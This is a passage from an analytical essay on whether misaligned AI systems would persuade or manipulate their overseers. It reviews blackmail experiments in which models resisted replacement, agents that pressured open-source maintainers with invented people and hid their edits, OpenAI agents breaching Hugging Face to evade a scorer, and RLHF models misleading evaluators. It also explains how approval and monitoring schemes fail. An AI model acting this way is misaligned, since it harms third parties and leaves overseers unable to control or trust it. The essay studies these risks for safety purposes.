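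Now suppose two people must agree. If the 200 work in 100 pairs and the members of each pair decide independently, the chance that both members of a given pair yield is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that this happens in at least one pair is about 1%. But if the second person yields half the time once the first has, the chance for each pair is 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, and the total rises to about 39%. The total stays under 5% only if the second person refuses about 95% of the time after the first has yielded.

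The pairs also have to be fixed. If any two of the 200 people can approve a request together, the chance that at least two yield in the year is about 60%, even if everyone decides independently. A system that has won over one person could then take the request to whichever colleague is most receptive.

A second person could easily yield half the time if both people rely on the same model. In the test case, the engineer agrees because the model has left out the facts that count against its request. Suppose a colleague who has to countersign asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs. If the assistant is another copy of the same model, it may have the same unintended aim and leave out the same facts. Both people would then make the same mistake, even if they are careful and neither defers to the other. The colleague's signature is a much better safeguard if the colleague has read the raw logs.

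*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) describes a false claim that reaches its target with the support of six other sources. All six trace back in some way to the same AI, so together they provide about as much evidence as one source. Asking the AI for the case against the claim doesn't help either, because it can supply the weakest counterarguments. Rushing suggests making it hard for copies of a model to coordinate, for instance by avoiding large shared memory banks, and using competing models to catch each other's lies. However, the competing models might collude, and it is hard to predict whether they would.

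The single-approver figure can also be less alarming if people's responses to an argument are correlated. If any argument that works on one of the 200 works on all of them, the chance of at least one success is 1% instead of 87%. Real staff would fall somewhere in between, since they share training and talk to each other but differ in temperament and workload.

Failed attempts can also expose the system. Suppose it needs to persuade only one person and approaches people one at a time, with a 1% chance of persuading each. If anyone who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it, and a single report ends the campaign, its chance of succeeding before it is reported is about 9%. Reporting protects best against crude methods. An engineer who is threatened has something to report, but may see nothing odd in a plausible request for more machines, even after turning it down.

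These figures show that the approval rules can matter as much as anyone's strength of character, but they don't estimate the real risk, because nobody knows the true value of the 1%. Even the most favourable result falls well short of the standard that Dassanayake and colleagues use as an illustration, a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies its own weights out of the company. Most permissions are far less dangerous than letting a model do that, which is a reason to reserve the strictest rules for the few that are comparably dangerous.

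### How influence over the public could cost control

Burtell and Woodside's account of the LaMDA engineer shows a model persuading someone by accident, but they are more worried about what persuasive AI could do to whole societies. They imagine the unregulated spread of systems more persuasive than 99% of people. If machines held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to follow those of the small group running the machines, or whatever beliefs the machines had an incentive to promote. This could happen without anyone approving a request or any system plotting an escape, so in the terms that Uuk and colleagues adopt, it would be closer to passive than active loss of control.

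Burtell and Woodside also give reasons to doubt that mass influence must be slow. Political campaigns depend on volunteers who knock on doors, and ideas usually spread from person to person, but a chatbot that already knows its users could tailor its message to each of millions of them at once. They fear an "ideological shock" for which political institutions are unprepared. If such a campaign decided an election, it could bring in a government that weakened the oversight of AI, affecting every developer in the country.

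Affection for AI systems could have political effects too. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed by Microsoft, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to an in-house study that Burtell and Woodside cite, conversations with it averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine for text messages between people. If enough users came to believe that their companions had interests of their own, they might vote for laws that made it harder to alter a model or shut it down. Such laws might be right if the users were right about the companions, but if they were wrong and a protected system was misaligned, the laws could bar its developer from correcting it.

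Laws like these count against the fourth premise. A law passed during a shift in public opinion can stay in force for decades, even if the shift fades. It can also take a decision away from the overseers, which even successful manipulation of a single engineer could not do.

The evidence on how easily opinions recover is mixed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that several leading models substantially raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when told that they could lie, but later corrections reversed the effect. The misled participants also passed on little of what the models had told them. Mock social media posts barely changed when a model had argued for a conspiracy, but improved a great deal when it had argued against one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans,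 and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable.

These findings suggest that mass influence is often reversible, provided that someone knows the truth and can reach the people who were misled. Researchers can do that easily because they know what each participant heard, but it would be much harder in a country in the middle of an election. The effects of a conversation can also last. In an earlier experiment that Dassanayake and colleagues cite, conversations with a model cut belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect lasted two months. Influence over engineers could be reversed too, since they see a model's mistakes every day and could come to trust it less.

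The effects of mass influence do seem hard to predict. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism and instead got the public to demand safer food. An AI system that campaigned for looser oversight would be competing with politicians, companies and other AI systems, and could frighten voters into demanding stricter rules. Persuading one person seems more predictable, since an engineer who agrees to provide forty machines will probably do so.

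### Officials, between the two groups

Officials, like engineers, are few, and some of them can decide whether a product goes on sale or a company must stop. But officials also answer to the public, either directly or through politicians, and engineers do not.

Rushing's main example is a busy politician whom an AI wants to turn against a longtime adviser. The AI raises concerns about the adviser directly, but the politician also has other reasons to doubt him. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent lately and hands much of his work to an AI. A think-tank report prepared with AI criticizes his past recommendations. The politician also receives angry constituent emails, some real and some synthetic, about an issue the adviser said to ignore. A month of this may be enough to turn the politician against him, particularly if the AI has been right about other things. Rushing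 concentrates on a pessimistic case in which AI systems outperform people at every kind of remote work and no measures limit their influence. Even in this case, Rushing claims only that the AI could persuade most people to do something slightly outlandish, and doubts that it would need to convince anyone of something as absurd as one plus one making three.

Influencing a few people and influencing many are hard to separate in this example, because the AI uses constituents to reach a single official. The official only has to believe that voters are angry, so the AI doesn't need a majority or even a real change in public opinion. Burtell and Woodside warn that automated posting could distort people's sense of how popular an idea is, and politicians pay more attention than most people to what seems popular.

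Many official decisions involve more people than an engineer's do, and opponents can often object to them in public, so manipulation works more slowly on officials than on engineers. But a misled official can do a kind of damage that an engineer can't, by failing to step in when a company has already lost control of its model and would rather not admit it.

### How far the claim holds

Overseers matter most while a misaligned system is still inside the company that developed it and needs a decision that one person can make alone and nobody can undo. Letting the weights leave the company is the clearest case. The system could not achieve this by persuading members of the public, however many, because they have no access to the weights.

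Most decisions are less clear-cut than this. If a manager can revoke a permission the next morning, winning over an engineer may gain the system little, and a change in the law could be worth far more. Once a system is running on computers its developer doesn't control, the engineers' permissions no longer restrain it, and any willing stranger can help it. Over many years, public opinion may matter more than any single overseer, because it helps determine what oversight the law requires and how much companies spend on it. The argument therefore doesn't show that overseers matter most in general, and it doesn't justify neglecting persuasion aimed at the public.

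A company may have good reason to protect its overseers first, even if it thinks that manipulation of the public is equally likely. It can decide this month that nobody moves model weights alone, and that the second person to approve a request must read the logs without the model's help. Nobody can change how the public forms its opinions that quickly. Burtell and Woodside considered banning persuasive AI, labelling it, making it truthful and holding its makers liable, and concluded that none of these would be fully effective.

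## Whether a misaligned system would need or try to persuade people

Requiring the second person who approves a request to read the raw logs guards against a model that tries to persuade staff. But a misaligned model might never try persuasion. It could instead exploit a flaw in the company's software, or it could already have all the access it needs.

### Why access helps with almost any aim

The theoretical case for expecting persuasion applies whatever the system's goal is. A system trying to prove theorems, top a benchmark or sell shoes would do better with more computing power, and it can't do any of these things after somebody switches it off. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the way very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation and gaining resources. Overseers at an AI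 company control both, so the system would have a reason to persuade them.

This explains why a system would want access, but not why it would get that access through people. Its choice of method depends on how likely each method is to work and how likely it is to get the system caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can expect 40 points towards its aim with its present access, 100 with wider access, and none if it is caught. Breaking in works 50% of the time, gets the system caught 20% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 62 points. Sending an engineer a slanted report works 30% of the time and gets the system caught 2% of the time, so the expected score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.68 × 40, or about 57 points, which makes breaking in the better choice.

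Suppose the company repairs its software, so that breaking in works only a quarter of the time and gets the model caught 40% of the time. The value of breaking in falls to 39 points, slightly less than doing nothing, and the slanted report becomes the better choice. Good technical security can therefore make manipulation more attractive.

An honest request that worked a quarter of the time and carried no risk would be worth 55 points, only two fewer than the slanted report. So the theory gives stronger support to the premise that a misaligned system would have reason to influence its overseers than to the claim that the influence would be manipulative. The theory also assumes that the system plans ahead and knows that a person could keep it from reaching its goal.

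### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments put models in a position where pressuring an overseer would help them. In the original version, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it with another model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the system card, the testing report Anthropic published with the model, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

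Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The survey study *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a summary of the results. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it, and at least one model from every major developer did so. In the main blackmail scenario, Anthropic reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Developers have since replaced these 2025 models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would do the same.

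Critics call the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic's description of the first one supports this. Anthropic designed it so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The 84% figure is therefore a bad estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. But the pleas, which the experimenters had to rule out to get blackmail, may be the more interesting result for whether a model would turn to persuasion, because they were attempts to change an overseer's mind.

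Another criticism is that the models were role-playing. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, where an affair revealed just before a shutdown is a plot device for a character to exploit. The usual reply is that a model with a working email account does the same damage whether or not it is role-playing. That is true once the model has sent the email, but it doesn't show that real workplaces contain the cues that would prompt the role-play. Most engineers, for example, don't leave evidence of an affair where a model can read it.

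Models can also recognise a test. In a further experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This may mean that recognising a test makes models behave better, and so that tests understate the danger. But Anthropic didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever led it to call the situation real in a particular run may also have made it more inclined to blackmail.

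### Pressure on software maintainers

Two incidents in 2026 involved real people. In both, the target was a maintainer of open-source software.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the earlier case as its target. He helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a change that might have made the library slightly faster, and he rejected it. A blog post accusing him of gatekeeping then appeared under the agent's name. Shambaugh believes that an AI agent wrote and published the post autonomously, to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case that week, also treated the agent as largely autonomous, because it had responded to the rejection with a link to its article.

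404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more cautious, referring to an "alleged AI agent" and warning that people are overhyping such agents. It gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where much of the surprising behaviour came from humans posing as AI.

At first nobody knew who owned the agent. Shambaugh later published a post titled *The Operator Came Forward*, so a person was running it, but that alone doesn't settle who decided on the attack. If the operator asked for the article, this was misuse. If the operator started the agent and left it alone, the case is closer to what the theory predicts, in which a system responds to a refusal by pressuring the person who refused. Either way, the article was poor persuasion, because Shambaugh responded by publicising the attack, and it drew attention to the agent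 that a quiet second attempt would have avoided.

The later incident is much better documented because it happened during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security exercise on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

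In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. It stopped every run within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

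No one had instructed the agent to deceive anybody, and no experimenter had left a compromising email for it to find. This partly answers the complaint about contrived scenarios. But AISI had created other unusual conditions. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought that necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

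AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how much it believed it was in a fictional test. In the blackmail experiments, a model seemed to behave better when it thought it was in a test. But here the worry is that an agent will deceive a real maintainer because it thinks the maintainer is part of a test. More realistic tests would not remove that danger, since the maintainer in this case was already real.

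The agent's motive was also more ordinary than the one in the blackmail experiments, because it was trying to finish its assigned task, though by means that nobody had authorised. AISI attributes its conduct to persistence, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that the agent was trying to stay in operation. The maintainer also could not have widened the agent's permissions at AISI. The incident is good evidence that a model may try to manipulate a person who controls something it wants, but weaker evidence that a model would act against the staff who supervise it.

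### The Hugging Face breach

Two weeks before the AISI incident, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used almost no persuasion, so the breach is the best evidence that a system can get far beyond its limits by technical means alone.

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to retrieve hidden data by attacking a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the specified way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt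 works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have just submitted their flags.

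The intrusion relied on flaws in Hugging Face's software and on login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They didn't need anyone's agreement for any of those steps.

One agent did consider asking a person for access. It had found email credentials and suggested to the other agents that it write to the owner of a restricted dataset. One of them vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent complied. It is odd that agents in the middle of a large hack rejected a polite request by email, and a single exchange can't show whether they would usually have done so.

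Other agents requested access to restricted datasets through Hugging Face's ordinary request system, and a few were successful. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether a person or an automatic rule approved these requests. They report that one agent chose a particular stolen account because it looked well established and so had a better chance of approval. If a dataset's owner had approved a request like that, the agent would have deceived the owner about who was asking.

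An agent also submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories under a bland and misleading description. Nobody accepted the change, but submitting it was enough to make Hugging Face's automated systems run some of the code. So the breach was not wholly technical, though persuasion contributed little to it.

The agents seldom seem to have thought about people at all. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid notice by humans. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did. A serious limitation of these findings is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. Agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack. The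 model's summary of the misleading code change did not make clear that the change's description was deceptive, and it could have passed over other deceptions too.

The agents did put pressure on one another. Some experiments on the scorer were likely to end the run of whichever agent carried them out, so coordinators recruited agents with little budget left and pressed those that hesitated. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the reluctant agent decided to go ahead.

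These sacrifices are evidence against the idea that every capable system tries to stay in operation, but they are consistent with instrumental convergence, which treats staying in operation as a means to an end. Many of the volunteers thought their own tasks were already lost, and their reasoning fits a system that gives up its own run when doing so serves its aim better. A company therefore can't assume that its models will try to avoid being shut down, or that a model which accepts shutdown calmly has no unintended aim. A company that has one model review another's requests also needs to know whether one can persuade the other.

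### Access that nobody had to ask for

The agents in both of the July incidents started with a lot of access, and no model had to argue for it. OpenAI had given its agents tools for running code and installing software, and many of them shared one set of credentials for the package store. Agents in a training run in May had used those credentials to build an earlier message board, without exploiting any flaw. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Both organisations had sensible reasons, since a test in which an agent can't install anything reveals little about what it could do in the hands of a capable attacker.

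OpenAI's staff also had chances to take access away. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store had failed under the load of agent activity, the company discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the message board was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking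 out of their test environments and failed to act on them.

The advice of 27 June would have suited a misaligned system, but according to OpenAI, the staff gave it without any prompting from the agents. Busy people with a test to finish can reach such a decision by themselves, which seems to be the biggest difficulty for the premise. Such decisions are a step towards the passive loss of control that Uuk and colleagues describe. The model in the test case would never have written to the engineer if the company had let every research model use unlimited machines.

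Yet both organisations have since made their defaults much stricter. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, cut the test environment's connections to the internet, and now decides workload by workload what may run again, subject to review. AISI intends to grant internet access only where its staff can justify it. These are reasonable repairs, and each replaces a standing permission or an open route with a person's decision. As in the arithmetic above, when the technical routes are closed, a system has more to gain from influencing the people who can make exceptions. It may also be well placed to do so, because the staff who must justify its access are likely to rely on its own reports about what the work requires.

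### When a system would turn to people

A misaligned system would not necessarily need to persuade its overseers. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems with very little help from anyone, starting from permissions that people had given them for good reasons. Both July incidents fit the narrower claim that a system is likely to try persuasion when a person controls the next step and it has found no easier way to proceed. The Mythos 5 agent had chosen a plan that required a maintainer's approval, so it tried to persuade the maintainer. Most of what OpenAI's agents sought was protected by software, so they attacked the software, and when they sought a dataset that somebody controlled, some of them asked for it.

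That is a conjecture from two incidents involving different models, and differences in training might explain the contrast just as well. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which may have made it more inclined to recruit them than to write to a stranger.

None of these incidents shows a model outside a simulation manipulating its own developer's staff into widening its access. Perhaps models have had no need to, or aren't yet persuasive enough to manipulate people who know how they work. It may also have happened unnoticed. AISI found its incident because of strange network traffic, and the attack on Hugging Face left stolen credentials and malicious files for investigators to find. A manipulated engineer's approval would leave no such trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that models don't do this.

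An agent can steal a credential by hacking, but hacking alone can't convince a safety committee that a model is fit for release, or get researchers to keep an unintended aim when they train the next version. The agent could forge the test results these people rely on, but that would be using technical means to deceive overseers, and it would work only if they believed the results.

Stolen access also tends to be short-lived. On 13 July, Hugging Face revoked the credentials that the agents were using and locked them out. Access that an engineer has approved can last much longer, since it looks legitimate. This difference may not matter for an aim that takes an afternoon, but a system whose aim takes months has a reason to seek its overseers' agreement even when it could manage without it.

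## Whether trained overseers could be persuaded

A system with good reason to seek an engineer's agreement may still fail to get it, either because the system isn't persuasive enough or because the engineer is hard to persuade. Researchers have good measurements of how well AI models persuade the public, but they know much less about how well models persuade the people who build and test AI systems.

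### What models can do to members of the public

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six models from four companies with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was a human or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics.

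The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversations did. The AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did.

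Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. At full speed, the AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When it was held to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at telling accurate claims from false ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether they thought the persuader had lied to them.

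In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p. All these effects faded. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured five to ten months after the policy conversations, and the effect on donations disappeared within five months.

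The AI's lead over debaters matters less for oversight, where the engineer in the test case hears only from the model, than it would in an election, where rival campaigns compete for the same voters. The total effect is more important for oversight. It was about 13 points out of 100, and whether that changes a decision depends on how close the person already was to agreeing. Among participants who began on the other side, 48% ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a lot of people to persuade in 15 minutes, but many people don't have strong opinions on policy and lose nothing by changing them.

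Google DeepMind, which has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, has studied the methods of persuasion more closely. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. One version of the instructions told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

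Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to manipulate, which is how often it uses such tactics, from its *efficacy*, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. Propensity depended heavily on the instructions. In conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions called for them, and 8.8% when they didn't. Efficacy depended on them much less. Among participants who started out against the favoured side, these shares had switched to it by the end:

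| Topic | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the model to manipulate people made it clearly better at changing their minds about supplements, but for policies and investments, the difference between the two versions of the model could easily be due to chance. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, so these tactics may backfire, though this is only a correlation.

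A company that screened its model's messages for scare tactics and guilt trips could therefore miss most of what makes them persuasive. It would also have trouble recognising the tactics, because the automated judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to count them was right on only 57% of deliberately difficult examples. The efficacy figures don't separate manipulation from fair persuasion. Participants may have moved towards the model's choice of investment partly because a conversation helped them understand the options better than a set of cards could.

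### From the public to overseers

None of these experiments set out to test AI company staff, and the participants were people who do online studies for pay. Even within the DeepMind research, success on one topic poorly predicted success on another, and people in India often responded differently from people in the UK and the US. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. An overseer's position also differs from a participant's in ways that could make persuasion harder or easier.

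Expertise should make overseers harder to persuade, since an engineer who knows how to run jobs on a cluster will notice some claims that make no sense. The evidence for this is thin, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much harder the more knowledgeable participants were to persuade. Outside the laboratory, the maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent put under pressure recognised its code as malicious and refused it, but the maintainer could inspect the code. An engineer who reads a model's account of three weeks of experiments may not know what happened in those runs, even if they are an expert in the field.

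Staff at an AI company also have some warning, since they know that models can mislead people. Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to help, according to earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. The gatekeepers in the AI-box games had a stronger warning, that the AI may be trying to get something from them, yet some of them gave in. An engineer's warning is vaguer because nearly all of a model's requests are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer handles 1,000 requests a year, one of which is manipulative, and that a warning leads the engineer to query half of all manipulative requests and 5% of honest ones. The engineer will make about 50 needless queries a year and have only an even chance of querying the manipulative request. After finding nothing wrong 50 times, the engineer may well stop asking.

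The stakes in the experiments were tiny, and people might think harder about a decision that could lose them their job. The DeepMind results on public policy weakly support this, since the model changed many opinions but had no clear effect on donations. About 15% of participants gave money after talking to it, compared with 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the model clearly affected whether people staked a bonus on their investment. Refusing a request can also hurt an engineer if it means missing a deadline. And the request in the test case, for a few extra machines, doesn't look important, so the engineer will probably give it little attention.

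Engineers can ask their colleagues for advice, while participants in both sets of experiments dealt with the persuader alone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage over persuaders who are strangers to the audience may not extend to those the audience already knows and trusts, so one sceptical remark from a respected colleague might outweigh a long report from the model. But the colleague has to hear about the request and know something about it that didn't come from the model.

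Repeated contact with a model could make an engineer harder or easier to persuade. Seeing its mistakes every day may reduce the engineer's trust, but daily conversations might also renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains or compounds persuasion. The fading they measured offers some protection against the slow change in company culture that Dassanayake and colleagues fear, but almost none against a request for access, because the engineer has to agree only for as long as it takes to change a permission.

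Engineers depend on the model's work, which is probably the difference that favours it most. If the model wrote the code, ran the experiments and summarised the results, the engineer has to go back to the logs for any other account of them. Checking claims also takes much longer than making them. At full speed, the AI in the policy experiments made 37 checkable claims in about 14 minutes, and an engineer who spent two minutes on each would need more than an hour to check them. A company could limit the length of a model's requests, but this wouldn't make the model harmless, since even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

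### People who check a model's work

In an older experiment, participants had to catch errors, which is closer to what overseers do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts. Another ten evaluators, all computer science or electronic engineering students, judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more when they were right.

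Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their work more often. On the questions about texts, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the student evaluators thought to run. Nobody had designed the training to produce this behavior. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their models.

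The models were small and are now out of date, and later work has challenged how Wen and colleagues trained them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training on the questions, the model saw only about the first tenth of a typical text, so it usually couldn't work out the answer. The automated judge that scored it didn't see the text at all, so the model could improve its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the experiment, the model's accuracy rose along with its score. They accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues replied that real reviewers often lack the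 time to check long documents too.

This criticism concerns how the models became convincing. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, who had the full text and still accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. The bugs also make the experiment more like some real oversight than its designers may have intended, because a judge that scores an argument without seeing the text is much like a manager who approves a model's requests based on its summaries. The percentages can't be applied to a modern company, but they are a reason to give evaluators the original material and enough time to read it.

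Models that seek approval have also reached the public. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. That flattery was crude enough for people to notice, but the problem is subtler when someone questions a model's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training teaches models to treat a challenge as a sign that they were wrong, so they may back down even when they were right. This looks the same as correcting a real mistake, so an engineer who asks a model whether it is sure, and sees it change its answer, may conclude that oversight is working when the model has only given in to the challenge.

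### The engineer who believed LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, is a rare example of a trained overseer who changed his mind about a system after talking with it. As far as anyone knows, LaMDA had no plan to convince him, and it gained no additional access because of his belief.

His case shows that a person with technical training can still come to hold such a belief, and may act on it against the company's wishes. It doesn't show that a model could steer an engineer towards a belief of the model's choosing, as the model in the test case does. It also doesn't show how common cases like his are, because we would need to know how many other Google staff talked to LaMDA and weren't persuaded. Even if such cases are very rare, they could matter to a company where any one of many people can grant access.

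Lemoine's colleagues could easily see that something unusual had happened, because his claim was extraordinary. They would have had less reason to object if LaMDA had convinced him that it was careful with computing resources. An engineer can form that impression from months of a model's good work, without any single conversation that a colleague might question.

### Whether trust matters more than rhetoric

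*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is mainly concerned with mundane beliefs of this kind. Rushing argues that it would usually be in people's interest to believe a very capable AI, because it would usually be right. A false claim would reach them among many useful ones, so they wouldn't notice anything to resist. Rushing therefore thinks people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. In Rushing's example, a politician dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician learned to listen when the AI objected.

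Rushing lists many influences on belief that have little to do with eloquence, including how useful a source has been in the past, what other people believe, who counts as an authority and how often someone hears a claim. An AI that chooses which documents a person sees could mislead them without saying anything false. People who check everything work more slowly, and Rushing expects them to lose out to people who don't. The pressure to skip checks would be strong at an AI company racing its competitors.

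One commenter on the post was unconvinced. Governments already rely on technical advisers whose aims differ from their own, such as specialists who exaggerate the threats in their field. These advisers have considerable influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them extremely persuasive, and they haven't brought down any democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to be similar, unless the issues became too complicated for decision-makers to follow even with help from rival advisers. The commenter also expected developers to control what their models say about the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned. Such control would help little in the test case, where the model only has to talk about machines.

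Rushing replied that human advisers have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advise still do most of the thinking. An AI, however, might summarise a politician's documents and conversations while also advising the politician's staff and colleagues. Rushing had more capable systems in mind than the commenter did, and the commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to them. The commenter still thought it odd to call this persuasion, since the argument hardly depends on the AI being persuasive.

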